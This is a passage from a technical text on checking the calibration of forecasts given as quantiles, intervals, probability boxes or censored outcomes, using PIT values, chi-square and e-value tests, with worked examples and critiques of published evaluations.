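Many AI systems give a few quantiles instead of a full distribution. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. Time series foundation models often do the same. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, note that the original Chronos samples whole paths, while its successors ChronosBolt and Chronos-2 give quantiles, which are much faster to produce.

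A forecast given as a few quantiles or a single interval determines only a range for the PIT value. If the outcome falls between the 25% and 50% quantiles, the PIT value is between 0.25 and 0.50.

### Two curves that bracket the CDF

Suppose a system forecasts the drive to the airport with the normal distribution N(50, 10²) but reports only the five quantiles, which are 37.2, 43.3, 50, 56.7 and 62.8 minutes. Two step functions mark the limits of what its CDF could be:

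- The floor at y is the highest stated level whose quantile is at or below y, or 0 if there is none.
- The ceiling at y is the lowest stated level whose quantile is above y, or 1 if there is none.

At 58 minutes, the floor is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.90. A CDF never falls, so every CDF with these quantiles lies between the two curves. It has reached 0.75 by 56.7 minutes and can't pass 0.90 before 62.8. Neither limit can be tightened, because the system might have put all the probability between those two quantiles just after 56.7 minutes, which would make the CDF 0.90 at 58 minutes, or just before 62.8, which would make it 0.75.

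Arnold and colleagues define the same two curves but call the floor the "upper" function and the ceiling the "lower" one. Their names refer to the outcomes, since a distribution with higher outcomes has a lower CDF.

### Counting outcomes between the quantiles

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall in each cell between neighbouring quantiles. If the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes continuous, a quarter of the outcomes should fall between the 25% and 50% quantiles, whatever the shape of the distributions. The table gives an example with 200 questions. The last column gives the height of each histogram bar, which is the cell's share of the outcomes divided by the cell's width.

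| Position of the outcome | PIT interval | Expected count | Observed count | Bar height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 10% quantile | 0 to 0.10 | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.10 to 0.25 | 30 | 28 | 0.93 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.25 to 0.50 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.50 to 0.75 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 |
| 75% to 90% | 0.75 to 0.90 | 30 | 26 | 0.87 |
| Above the 90% quantile | 0.90 to 1 | 20 | 28 | 1.40 |

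Pearson's chi-square statistic is

400/20 + 4/30 + 100/50 + 144/50 + 16/30 + 64/20 = 28.7.

Six cells and no fitted parameters give 5 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% critical value is 11.1. A calibrated forecaster would produce a statistic as large as the observed one about three times in 100,000.

Most of the total comes from the first cell, where outcomes landed twice as often as stated. The excess above the 90% quantile is smaller and could almost be chance. The interval from the 10% to the 90% quantile contains 132 of the 200 outcomes, or 66% instead of 80%. The forecasts are therefore too narrow, most clearly at the low end.

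The chi-square approximation needs reasonably large expected counts. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the common rule of at least 5 per cell, which means at least 50 questions for these five quantiles. The European Covid-19 Forecast Hub collects 23 quantiles from 1% to 99%, so the rule would require at least 500 forecasts. With fewer forecasts, the evaluator can merge the outer cells or simulate the critical value by randomly assigning each outcome to a cell according to the stated probabilities.

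Bosse and colleagues, whose software handles the Hub's forecasts, advise against formal tests of uniformity in most applied settings because forecasts are often correlated. Plotting the share of outcomes below each quantile against that quantile's level is still informative. In the example, these shares are 20%, 34%, 54%, 73% and 86%.

Cell counts don't show where outcomes fall within a cell. The 28 outcomes above the 90% quantile might exceed it by a minute or by three hours, and the statistic would be the same. The system never stated a probability for a three-hour drive, so the frequency of such drives can't be checked against a forecast. This matters most to users who care about extremes. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a model trained on levels from 10% to 90% can't reliably supply the 1% or 99% quantile, and they recommend retraining it instead of extrapolating.

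The loss of power is moderate for ordinary errors. For normal distributions, a test on the counts in these six cells detects a small bias about as well as a test on exact PIT values from 94% as many cases. For a small error in spread, the equivalent is 69% as many cases. Adding the 5% and 95% quantiles raises that 69% to 82%, because the tails hold most of the evidence about spread.

### Calibration as a stochastic order

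Arnold and colleagues use stochastic order to define calibration for quantile forecasts without filling in the missing parts of the CDF. One random quantity is stochastically smaller than another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely as the other to be at or below that threshold. For example, one roll of a die is stochastically smaller than the higher of two rolls. The single roll is at most 3 half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for the higher of two.

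Each outcome has a PIT interval that runs from the floor to the ceiling. A set of quantile forecasts is calibrated if the lower ends of these intervals are stochastically smaller than a uniform variable and the upper ends are stochastically larger. Any system whose full PIT is uniform meets this condition, because the PIT value always lies between the two ends.

When outcomes are continuous, the definition requires every cell to have its stated probability. The upper end is at most 0.10 exactly when the outcome is below the 10% quantile, so the condition on the upper ends allows this in at most 10% of cases. The lower end is less than 0.10 in exactly the same cases, and the condition on the lower ends requires these to be at least 10%. The share must therefore be exactly 10%, and the same reasoning applies at each level. In the example with 200 questions, the upper ends violate the definition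 at 0.10, where the observed share is 20%.

### An e-value test for quantile forecasts

To monitor quantile forecasts as outcomes arrive, Arnold and colleagues build e-values, the betting payoffs described earlier, from the stochastic order.

A gambler places one bet on the lower ends and another on the upper ends. The first bet pays the value of an increasing density at the lower end. A calibrated forecaster's lower ends are stochastically smaller than uniform, so the expected payoff is at most 1, its value under a uniform distribution. The second bet pays the value of a decreasing density at the upper end, and its expected payoff is also at most 1 because the upper ends are stochastically larger than uniform. Arnold and colleagues prove that, among densities, essentially only monotone ones guarantee this limit. They multiply the gambler's capital by the average of the two payoffs.

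Suppose the gambler suspects that too many outcomes fall below the 10% quantile. The decreasing density could have a height of 2 from 0 to 0.10 and 8/9 from 0.10 to 1. The bet doubles the stake when an outcome falls below the 10% quantile and otherwise reduces it to 89%. If the true share is 20%, as in the table, this bet alone typically turns 1 unit into 20 after about 67 cases. Averaging it with a neutral bet on the lower ends, which always returns its stake, raises this to about 85 cases.

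A coarse grid reduces the expected payoff of bets that use smooth densities. Suppose the first bet uses the density 2z, which rises evenly from 0 to 2. Evaluated at the lower ends of the six cells, its expected payoff under calibration is only 0.81, so the gambler loses an average of 19% of the stake on each case. With 19 evenly spaced quantiles, the average loss would be 5%. Paying the average height of the density across each cell instead restores the expected payoff to 1 and keeps the density increasing.

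The Grenander estimator, which fits a monotone density made of flat steps, makes this correction automatically. In simulations with 19 quantiles and 360 cases, it gave more power than a smooth alternative that doesn't adapt to the grid. It detected errors in spread more often than a pair of one-sided KS tests did, but detected bias less often. As in the earlier simulations, the e-value tests had the advantage of stopping at the first rejection.

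### What interpolation assumes

Evaluators often fill in the rest of the CDF so they can calculate ordinary PIT values or scores. Merrill and colleagues join the stated quantiles with straight lines, which assumes that probability is spread evenly between neighboring quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe other options, including smooth curves and fitting a family of distributions. For example, any two quantiles determine a normal distribution, and the evaluator can use the other stated quantiles to check whether a normal shape was reasonable. But infinitely many distributions fit any finite set of quantiles, so the result depends partly on which one the evaluator chooses.

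When the true forecast is normal, interpolating linearly between adjacent quantiles changes the PIT value by at most about 0.01. That error is smaller than the critical value of a KS test with fewer than about 15,000 cases.

The tails cause more problems. Suppose the evaluator extends the last straight line at each end until it reaches 0 at 33.1 minutes and 1 at 66.9 minutes. Then 4.6% of drives get a PIT value of exactly 0 and another 4.6% get exactly 1, even though the system's forecasts are correct. In a histogram with 20 bars, the first and last would each contain 6.9% of the values instead of 5%, and the system would look overconfident.

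Interpolation also distorts the PIT in the middle of a forecast with two peaks. Suppose a drive takes 40 to 50 minutes if a bridge is open, which has probability 60%, and 70 to 80 minutes otherwise, with the probability spread evenly within each range. The median is 48.3 minutes and the 75% quantile is 73.8. Straight-line interpolation assumes that a quarter of drives are spread evenly between these quantiles, but no drive takes between 50 and 70 minutes. The interpolated PIT therefore has no values between about 0.52 and 0.71, where a uniform distribution would have almost 20% of them. The cell counts for the same forecasts would be correct.

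Interpolation can also hide errors. Suppose the system's own distribution puts its last 10% of probability between 62.8 and 64 minutes, while real drives follow the normal distribution. About 8% of drives exceed 64 minutes, and the system's full CDF would give them PIT values of exactly 1. An evaluator who fills in a normal tail gets evenly spread values instead. The histogram is then flat because the evaluator's assumed tail happens to be more accurate than the system's.

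Regrouping the interpolated values can weaken the evidence too. If the 200 outcomes in the table are spread evenly within their cells, a histogram with five bars of equal width has counts of about 59, 33, 31, 31 and 45. The chi-square statistic falls to 14.3 on 4 degrees of freedom, and the p-value rises from about 0.00003 to 0.006. The first bar combines the large excess below the 10% quantile with outcomes above that quantile, and the second combines part of a cell whose count is nearly right with part of one whose count is too low.

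Histogram bars should therefore start and end at the forecast's stated quantile levels. *get_pit_histogram function*, a help page for Bosse and colleagues' software, warns that setting the number of bins may fail for quantile forecasts and recommends giving explicit break points instead.

Some software, such as k-diagram's `kdiagram.utils.compute_pit`, uses a cruder shortcut and sets the PIT to the fraction of stated quantiles at or below the outcome. For levels of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, the possible values are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but calibrated forecasts don't produce them equally often. A histogram with five equal-width bins, counting the value 1 in the last bin, would have 10%, 15%, 25%, 25% and 25% of the outcomes in its bins, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too low. For evenly spaced levels such as the nine deciles, calibrated forecasts produce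 the ten possible values equally often, so the evaluator can treat them like ranks.

Interpolation remains useful for scores such as the CRPS, which need a full CDF. Merrill and colleagues checked that interpolation had not produced their main finding, that more capable models can make worse long-range forecasts. They took ten sampled forecasts per series from versions of the Llama 3.1 language model, calculated the CRPS directly from the samples, and found the same pattern. They also reported the share of outcomes below each stated quantile, which needs no interpolation.

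### Outcomes equal to a quantile, and quantiles that cross

People and language models often give round numbers, so an outcome may exactly equal a stated quantile. If the system states a median of 50 minutes and the drive takes 50, the outcome is on the border between two cells. Always putting such cases in the lower cell makes the forecasts look too high. When the forecast CDF is continuous and the match comes only from rounding, the evaluator can count the case as half in each cell.

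When the outcome is a count, the CDF may jump at the quantile, and several quantiles may coincide. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 1 has quantiles of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 at the five levels. The outcome is at or below the median 74% of the time and strictly below it 37% of the time, so neither share should equal 50%. What a calibrated forecaster must satisfy at every level α is

share of outcomes below the quantile ≤ α ≤ share at or below the quantile.

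The evaluator can test each side for a violation larger than chance would explain, correcting for the number of tests. If the stated quantiles all differ, these inequalities are equivalent to Arnold and colleagues' definition, which randomises the ends of an outcome's probability range when the outcome equals a quantile. For an outcome equal to the stated median, the lower end is a random point between 0.25 and 0.50, and the upper end is the matching point between 0.50 and 0.75. The range is wide because the jump at the median could have started as low as 0.25 and ended as high as 0.75.

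Quantiles cross when a higher quantile has a lower value, which is impossible in any distribution. Suppose a system states a median of 52 minutes and a 75% quantile of 50 for a drive that takes 51. The drive's PIT value would have to be at most 0.50, because 51 is below the median, and at least 0.75, because 51 is above the 75% quantile. Crossing is usually repaired by sorting the values into increasing order, which here makes the median 50 and the 75% quantile 52, so the drive falls between them. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend sorting after smoothing quantile curves over time.

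Sorting crossed quantiles changes the forecast, so the calibration result applies to the sorted version. The evaluator should report how often sorting was needed. Discarding forecasts with crossed quantiles instead could bias the result if crossing is more common on the hardest questions.

### A single interval

A single 90% interval supports a test of coverage and, on its own, little else. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) used such intervals for 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, including one about the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. They counted an outcome on an endpoint as inside the interval. They also tried a prompt that asked for an interval without naming a probability. These intervals can be compared for width and accuracy, but they can't be tested for calibration because they have no nominal level.

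If the evaluator asked for a central 90% interval, they can test the misses on each side separately. Of 200 outcomes, 10 should fall below the interval, 180 inside and 10 above. If the actual counts are 2, 180 and 18, coverage is exactly 90%, but the chi-square statistic for the three cells is 12.8, above the 5% critical value of 6.0 on 2 degrees of freedom. The system's forecasts are too low or have too short an upper tail.

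The same test can reject a perfect forecaster whose intervals aren't central. The earlier forecast of the days until the next power cut was an exponential distribution with a mean of 40. Its central 90% interval runs from 2 to 120 days, but its shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 92. If the system reports the shortest interval for 200 such questions, about 20 outcomes will fall above it and none below. An evaluator who expected 10 on each side would get a statistic of 20 and wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too low.

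Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt requests a lower value, a median and an upper value, but it doesn't say that the tails should be equal. Checking whether outcomes miss equally often on each side therefore isn't a valid test of those intervals. The lower value could be anything from the bottom of the distribution to its 10% quantile. The evaluator can still test the median by checking whether half of the outcomes fall below it. Asking for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles would remove the ambiguity.

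Coverage detects errors in spread fairly well, even though it records only whether each outcome fell inside the interval. For normal distributions and central 90% intervals, coverage on 100 cases detects a small error in spread about as well as exact PIT values on 64 cases, almost matching the five quantiles. Coverage barely detects a small bias, but counting outcomes above and below the interval separately detects one about as well as exact PIT values on 43 cases.

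A single interval can be almost useless for detecting errors in a distribution's shape. The table shows two distributions for the duration of the drive to the airport, both with a central 90% interval of 33.6 to 66.4 minutes. The first is the normal distribution used throughout. The second is for a road with a bridge that is equally likely to be open or closed.

| Drive time in minutes | Normal distribution | Road with a bridge |
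|---|---|---|
| Under 33.6 | 5% | 5% |
| 33.6 to 40 | 11% | 45% |
| 40 to 60 | 68% | 0% |
| 60 to 66.4 | 11% | 45% |
| Over 66.4 | 5% | 5% |

The chance of a drive longer than an hour is 16% under the normal distribution and 50% on the road with the bridge. If the system computes its intervals from the normal distribution but the drives are on the road with the bridge, the intervals will have perfect coverage, with equal numbers of misses on each side, but someone who allows an hour for the drive will be late half the time. Adding the median to the forecast wouldn't reveal the error, because half of the drives on the road with the bridge also take less than 50 minutes. Adding the 25% and 75% quantiles would, because half of the drives would fall below the stated 25% quantile of 43.3 minutes.

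## Forecasts stated as bounds and outcomes known only within a range

A system that reports only a 90% interval for the drive to the airport may have a complete distribution and show the evaluator only a small part of it. Some forecasters have no complete distribution to report. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) gives the example of someone who isn't sure that a coin is fair and states only that the probability of heads lies between 1/4 and 3/4, a belief that no single probability can express.

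A 10% quantile for a continuous quantity implies that exactly 10% of outcomes will fall below it. If a forecast gives only bounds, the share just has to lie within the stated range, so fewer outcomes count as evidence against the forecast.

### Probability boxes

A probability box (p-box) is a pair of CDFs, a lower one A and an upper one B, between which the forecaster says the distribution lies. The claim is that the CDF F satisfies

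A(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ B(y) for every y.

Suppose a system forecasts how many degrees tomorrow's temperature will be above or below the seasonal average. Its forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but it gives the mean only as a range from −1 to 1. At any temperature y, the CDF is highest if the mean is −1 and lowest if the mean is 1, so the upper bound is B(y) = Φ(y + 1) and the lower bound is A(y) = Φ(y − 1). If the outcome is 0.5, the PIT interval runs from Φ(−0.5) to Φ(1.5), or about 0.31 to 0.93.

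The p-box contains every distribution whose CDF stays between the bounds, including distributions that are not normal. For example, a CDF inside the box can jump from 0.16 to 0.84 at zero degrees, which puts 68% of the probability on exactly that temperature. A forecaster who reports only the box therefore drops the original claim that the distribution is normal.

If the true distribution is continuous and inside the box on every occasion, the ends of the PIT intervals meet the same stochastic order condition as those of calibrated quantile forecasts. In the long run,

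share of cases with B(Y) ≤ u ≤ u ≤ share of cases with A(Y) ≤ u

for every u between 0 and 1. For quantile forecasts, the two shares coincide at the stated levels, but with a p-box they can stay far apart. If the true mean in the temperature example is always 0, the shares at u = 0.05 are 0.4% and 26%.

This slack makes errors harder to detect. Suppose the temperatures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts their distribution outside the p-box. The largest long-run gap between the CDF of the PIT and the diagonal is 0.16 for the precise forecast N(0, 1), which reaches the critical value of a one-sided 5% KS test at about 60 cases. The largest violation of the inequalities for the p-box is 0.045, which reaches the critical value at about 740 cases.

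### Pooling PIT intervals

Engineers who check simulations against experiments often work with p-boxes. In *Validation of imprecise probability models*, Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg measure the mismatch between a predicted distribution and observations by the area between the predicted and empirical CDFs. This area metric is in the units of the outcome. For the forecast N(50, 10²) and a single drive of 58 minutes, it is 10.4 minutes.

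When every observation has its own forecast, Ferson and colleagues use u-pooling. They convert each observation to its PIT value, which they call u, and take the area between the empirical CDF of the u-values and the diagonal. The area has no units and can't exceed 0.5. The overconfident forecaster who states N(0, 0.5²) for outcomes from N(0, 1) has a long-run area of 0.10. With 100 cases, a calibrated forecaster has an average area of about 0.03 by chance alone.

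A p-box gives an interval of u-values for each case. The empirical CDFs of the lower and upper ends of these intervals bound the empirical CDF of the exact u-values. When comparing a distribution with such bounds, Ferson and colleagues count only the area by which it lies outside them. By this measure, the mismatch is zero if the diagonal stays between the two curves.

They defend this rule with the example of a regional maximum temperature. A forecast of 20 to 40°C is a weaker claim than a forecast of exactly 30°C, and if the temperature reaches 37°C, only the weaker claim is correct. If a measure penalised the width of the range, forecasters would get no credit for admitting doubt, and an analysis of uncertainty would have no value as evidence. They also appeal to the ordinary meaning of distance. The distance between England and France is the width of the Channel at its narrowest, even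 though Newcastle and Marseille are much further apart.

One objection is that a vacuous forecast then gets a perfect result. If a forecaster always gives 0 as the lower bound and 1 as the upper bound, every PIT interval runs from 0 to 1 and the diagonal always lies between the pooled curves. Ferson and colleagues accept this. They consider a vacuous prediction certainly true but not very useful, and think evaluators should judge accuracy and precision separately. *Model Validation under Both Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Oberkampf and Ferson, 2007) more cautiously describes a result of zero as a lack of evidence that prediction and experiment disagree, which suits a vacuous forecast better than "perfect agreement".

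Ferson and colleagues consider stricter measures. One is zero only if the prediction and the data have identical bounds. They reject it because a forecaster would have to add uncertainty to match a poor measuring instrument. Another is the range from the smallest to the largest area that the bounds allow. For u-pooling, this range would be 0 to 0.5 for a vacuous forecaster, but a single number near 0 for a precise, calibrated forecaster with many cases. However, the largest area is hard to compute for p-boxes in general, and Ferson and colleagues expect the smallest area to be more useful in most applications.

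### A zero error from very wide bounds

Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, use u-pooling to evaluate a method that turns a model's predictions into p-boxes. The method learns how far the predictions tend to be from the data, then widens the bounds to include every distribution within that distance. It widens them further for inputs unlike the training data.

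The paper gives two incompatible definitions of the pooled error. In the text, the error is the area between the pooled curves and the uniform distribution. The formula integrates the gap between the two pooled curves and doesn't involve the uniform distribution. This integral equals the average length of the PIT intervals, because each case contributes to the gap only at values of u inside its own interval.

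The table gives the long-run values of both quantities for five forecasters when the outcomes come from N(0, 1). The last column gives the breadth, the area between the p-box's lower and upper CDFs, in the units of the outcome.

| Forecast | Distance to the uniform | Average length of PIT interval | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, mean between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 2 |
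| Vacuous | 0 | 1 | Unlimited |
| N(1, 1) | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, mean between 1 and 3 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 2 |

The vacuous forecast has the best possible distance but the worst possible average length. The formula gives the precise but biased forecast N(1, 1) a perfect score of zero.

Chen and Ferson compared their method with two neural network methods that give precise distributions. They tested each method on eight standard datasets, with inputs similar to the training data and with inputs further away. The precise methods had pooled errors between 0.06 and 0.46. The printed formula would have given these methods an error of zero every time, so the reported errors can't have come from it. The p-box method had an error of 0.00 in 15 of its 16 tests and 0.01 in the other, with 100% coverage in all 16.

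The breadths show how informative these zeros are. Chen and Ferson divide the breadth by the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcomes, so a value of 1 means the area between the bounds equals the width of the range containing the middle 90% of outcomes. The table gives results for four of the datasets, on inputs similar to the training data. The last column is for the simpler of the two precise methods, which predicts a mean and a variance.

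| Dataset | Pooled error, p-boxes | Scaled breadth, p-boxes | Pooled error, precise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Boston | 0.00 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Power Plant | 0.00 | 65.36 | 0.06 |
| Naval Propulsion | 0.00 | 234.64 | 0.28 |

For a p-box of normal distributions that differ only in their means, the breadth equals the range of the means. The middle 90% of the airport drives span about 33 minutes, so a scaled breadth of 235 would mean the forecaster couldn't narrow the mean drive time to a range of five days.

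The most likely explanation, which Chen and Ferson don't discuss, is that they computed the distance described in the text and that the p-boxes were so wide that the diagonal stayed between the pooled curves. The documentation of pyuncertainnumber, a Python package for such calculations, describes a distance of this kind, which is zero whenever two intervals overlap. If so, the zero error and full coverage on the Naval Propulsion data are almost no evidence that the method works. The Yacht result is better evidence because its bounds were much narrower.

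The widest p-boxes may still have been informative about likely outcomes, since their bounds could be close together in the middle and far apart in the extreme tails. The average length of the PIT intervals would help to show whether this was so. The printed formula is useless as a measure of calibration error, but it would have given that average.

### Bounds on the probability of an event

A forecaster can also state bounds on the probability of a yes/no event, such as a 20% to 40% chance that a flight will be delayed. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration for such forecasts on a finite set of events. The forecasts are imprecisely calibrated if

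sum of lower probabilities ≤ number of events that happen ≤ sum of upper probabilities.

If a forecaster puts the probability of delay between 20% and 40% for each of 100 flights, the forecasts are imprecisely calibrated only if between 20 and 40 of the flights are delayed. Someone who owes 200 euros for each delay can then expect to pay between 4,000 and 8,000 euros in total. If the payment differs between flights, the condition has to hold separately for the flights at each amount. Höltgen points out that a forecaster who always states bounds of 0% and 100% is always imprecisely calibrated.

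The condition applies to totals, so errors in different groups can cancel, as they can with precise forecasts. The evaluator should therefore also check each group of flights with the same stated bounds.

The definition also makes no allowance for chance, because it describes what happened on a particular set of events. If every flight really has a 40% chance of delay, the bounds of 20% and 40% are correct, but more than 40 of 100 independent flights will be delayed about 46% of the time. An evaluator should reject the bounds only if the count would be improbable at the nearer bound. At the 5% level, this means rejecting them if 13 or fewer flights are delayed, or 49 or more.

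### Interval forecasts in place of random numbers

In online calibration, a forecaster states a probability for one event after another, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses the outcomes. The forecaster succeeds if events given about the same probability happen about that often. No forecaster who states a single probability for each event by a fixed rule can guarantee this, because the opponent can make an event happen whenever its stated probability is 50% or less and prevent it otherwise.

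A forecaster usually stays calibrated against an opponent by drawing the forecast at random from nearby probabilities after the opponent has fixed the chance of the event. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, replace the random draw with a narrow interval. The evaluator then uses the endpoint closer to the outcome, which is the upper one if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't.

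One algorithm for forecasting rain uses a grid of probabilities, such as 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and records how often it has rained after each. If the rain frequency for one of them is within five percentage points of its stated value, the algorithm states that probability. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring probabilities, say 25% and 35%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. The algorithm then states "25% to 35%". A dry day counts as a 25% forecast and lowers the frequency that was too high, while a wet day counts as a 35% forecast and raises the frequency that was too low.

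With this grid, the average calibration error beyond a tolerance of five percentage points is at most 10/T after T days, or 0.01 after 1,000 days. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the worst-case error of randomised forecasts can't shrink faster than 1/√T. Forecasting for 100 times as many days therefore divides the bound on the interval forecaster's error by 100, but the best guarantee for randomised forecasts by only ten.

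Without the limit on width, the forecaster could state "0% to 100%" every day and have no error, because the evaluator would always use the endpoint that matched the outcome. Even with the limit, calibration is not evidence of knowledge about the weather, because the algorithm uses only its own record of past forecasts and outcomes.

### Why width needs its own measure

For precise forecasts, a proper scoring rule such as the CRPS rewards calibration and sharpness in one number. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no useful equivalent exists for forecasters who believe only that the distribution belongs to some set. They call a score proper if honestly reporting that set gives an expected score at least as good as any other report, whichever distribution in the set is true. Every score that is proper in this sense gives the same result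 to every forecast.

Comparing a completely ignorant forecaster with one who has a precise belief shows why. Suppose higher scores are better. The ignorant forecaster's set includes, for each outcome, a distribution that makes it certain, so their vacuous report must score at least as well as any other report for every outcome. But the precise forecaster must expect to score at least as well by stating their belief as by giving the vacuous report. Both conditions can hold only if the two reports get the same score for every outcome the precise forecaster considers possible.

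Singh and colleagues avoid this problem when the forecasts serve a particular decision. The decision-maker tells the forecaster in advance which rules they might use to combine the distributions in the set and how likely they are to use each one, then picks a rule at random after receiving the forecast. The forecaster's reward is a share of what the decision-maker gains. This makes honesty the best strategy, but the score depends on the decision, so it can't serve as a general measure of forecast quality.

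An evaluator without such a decision should report two numbers: how far the outcomes violate the bounds and how wide the bounds are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) accounts for width by defining a method for updating sets of probabilities as sharply calibrated if it is calibrated and no strictly narrower method is also calibrated.

Breadth is usually the safer measure of width, because it depends only on the forecast. The average length of the PIT intervals also depends on the outcomes, and it can fall when the forecasts are wrong. In the earlier table, shifting the range of means from [−1, 1] to [1, 3] left the breadth at 2 but cut the average length from 0.52 to 0.22, because more outcomes fell in the lower tail of every distribution in the box. But the extreme tails alone can make the breadth huge, so both measures are worth reporting.

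### Rounded and out-of-range outcomes

A precise forecast also gives a PIT interval if the evaluator knows the outcome only within a range. Ferson and colleagues list many causes of such ranges, including rounding, missing data and concentrations too low for an instrument to detect. If the forecast for the drive is N(50, 10²) and the driver reports "an hour, to the nearest ten minutes", the time was between 55 and 65 minutes and the PIT interval runs from 0.69 to 0.93. If an app records times only up to an hour and the drive takes longer, the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

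Ferson and colleagues treat an uncertain observation like an uncertain prediction and count only the mismatch that must exist. If a model predicts 30% and the measurement shows only that the true value was between 35% and 75%, they count a mismatch of 5 percentage points. They argue that a model shouldn't be penalized for imprecise measurements. The drawback is that very poor data can't count against any model.

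The evaluator can avoid this loss when the range comes from rounding or fixed recording limits, because the recording rule is known in advance. The forecast then gives an exact probability for every possible record. In the example, "an hour" has a probability of 0.93 − 0.69 = 0.24. The evaluator can treat the records as discrete outcomes and use the randomised PIT or the nonrandomised histogram as usual. Neither method detects errors in how the forecast divides its probability within a recorded range.

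### Censored outcomes

The limit on what the evaluator can observe often differs from case to case. In a medical study that forecasts how long patients will live, some patients are still alive when the study ends and others leave earlier. The evaluator knows only that these patients lived at least until they were last seen. Statisticians call such outcomes censored, and survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with them.

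In *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), Haider and co-authors proposed a PIT check for this setting called D-calibration. It uses the survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), which is the forecast probability of living beyond time t. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) uses the PIT theorem to derive why S(T) should be uniform. If F(T) is uniform for the actual survival time T, so is S(T), because S(T) = 1 − F(T). Haider and co-authors sort the S(T) values into ten equal bins and apply Pearson's chi-square test.

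The method divides a censored case among the bins it could belong to. Suppose a system forecasts the time until the next power cut with an exponential distribution that has a mean of 40 days, and monitoring stops after 12 days without a cut. S(12), the forecast probability of going more than 12 days without a cut, is 0.74, so the value of S at the actual time of the cut must be between 0 and 0.74. The method spreads the case's weight evenly over that range. Each of the seven bins from 0 to 0.7 gets 13.5% of the weight, the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 gets 5.5%, and the top two bins get none.

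*Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) explains the weights as the probabilities that the value falls in each bin, given the forecast and given that the event hadn't happened by the time of censoring. This is correct for a calibrated forecast if censoring is independent of the event time, given the information behind the forecast. A study that ends on a fixed date often comes close to meeting this condition. The condition fails when patients leave because they are getting worse. They tend to die soon after leaving, but the method spreads their weight over all later times. This makes survival look longer than it was, so an overoptimistic forecaster may pass the calibration check. *Position* (2025) also warns that D-calibration is not robust to dependent censoring when the evaluator handles censored cases with the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates a single survival curve for a whole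 group.

The test can have little power even when censoring is independent, because the forecast itself determines how the weight of a censored outcome is spread. Suppose the system gives each of 100 towns the same forecast for the time until its next power cut, with a mean of 40 days, but the true mean is 20 days and monitoring lasts only four days. About 18 towns have a power cut, compared with 9.5 expected. Each of the other 82 contributes weight spread evenly over nearly the whole range. The chi-square statistic is about 8, well below the critical value of 16.9, so the system passes even though power cuts occur at twice the forecast rate. As with the nonrandomised histogram, the usual critical value is too large when weights are spread.

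The published results fit this pattern. Haider and co-authors tested five models that predict individual survival curves on eight medical datasets. All five models passed on the two datasets where more than 80% of patients were censored, with p-values of at least 0.757. On the other six, they passed 16 of the 28 tests they could complete. Small samples can't fully explain the passes, because one of the two heavily censored datasets had 1,095 patients, of whom about 150 died during follow-up.

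They also tested the Kaplan–Meier curve, which gives every patient the same forecast, and its p-value was 1.000 on all eight datasets. This forecast should pass for the same reason as trainZ, the uninformative galaxy forecaster. But a valid test's p-values vary between 0 and 1 even for a perfect forecaster, so eight values of 1.000 show that these histograms were flatter than chance would make them. Besides the spread weights, the way they divided the data probably contributed. They sorted patients by survival time and assigned them to five groups in turn, so each test group closely resembled the patients used to estimate the curve.

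Another check, 1-calibration, compares predicted and observed survival at one chosen time among patients with similar predictions. It can find errors that cancel out in the pooled histogram. For patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, one version of the Cox model passed D-calibration but failed 1-calibration at all five times tested.

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume independent censoring can leave each censored case as an interval. The resulting bounds can be nearly uninformative. If 86% of the patients are censored, the share of PIT values above 0.9 may be uncertain by as much as 86 percentage points. But the bounds show how much information is missing, whereas spreading each censored case's weight over its interval produces a histogram that looks like ordinary data.

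The lower part of the PIT distribution may still be fully observed. If no case drops out before its observation is due to stop at time c, the evaluator knows whether each PIT value is at most u, for any u up to the lowest F(c) among the cases. In the power cut example, every town was monitored for four days and F(4) is 0.095, so a calibrated system would have about 9.5% of its PIT values at or below 0.095. The actual share is 18%. If the towns are independent, a calibrated system would have a share that high less than 1% of the time.

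## What the checks have found in language models and time series models

Language models usually state intervals that are too narrow, by more than chance or discrete outcomes can explain. Time series foundation models come closer to their nominal coverage on average, but they have large errors at particular forecast steps and for particular predicted values. Most studies collected only one interval or a few quantiles per forecast, so they show little of the PIT distribution beyond coverage.

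### Forecasts of numbers in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko used 1,000 news questions that all resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and tested only models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, each model could search an archive of about 320,000 articles before producing a 90% interval.

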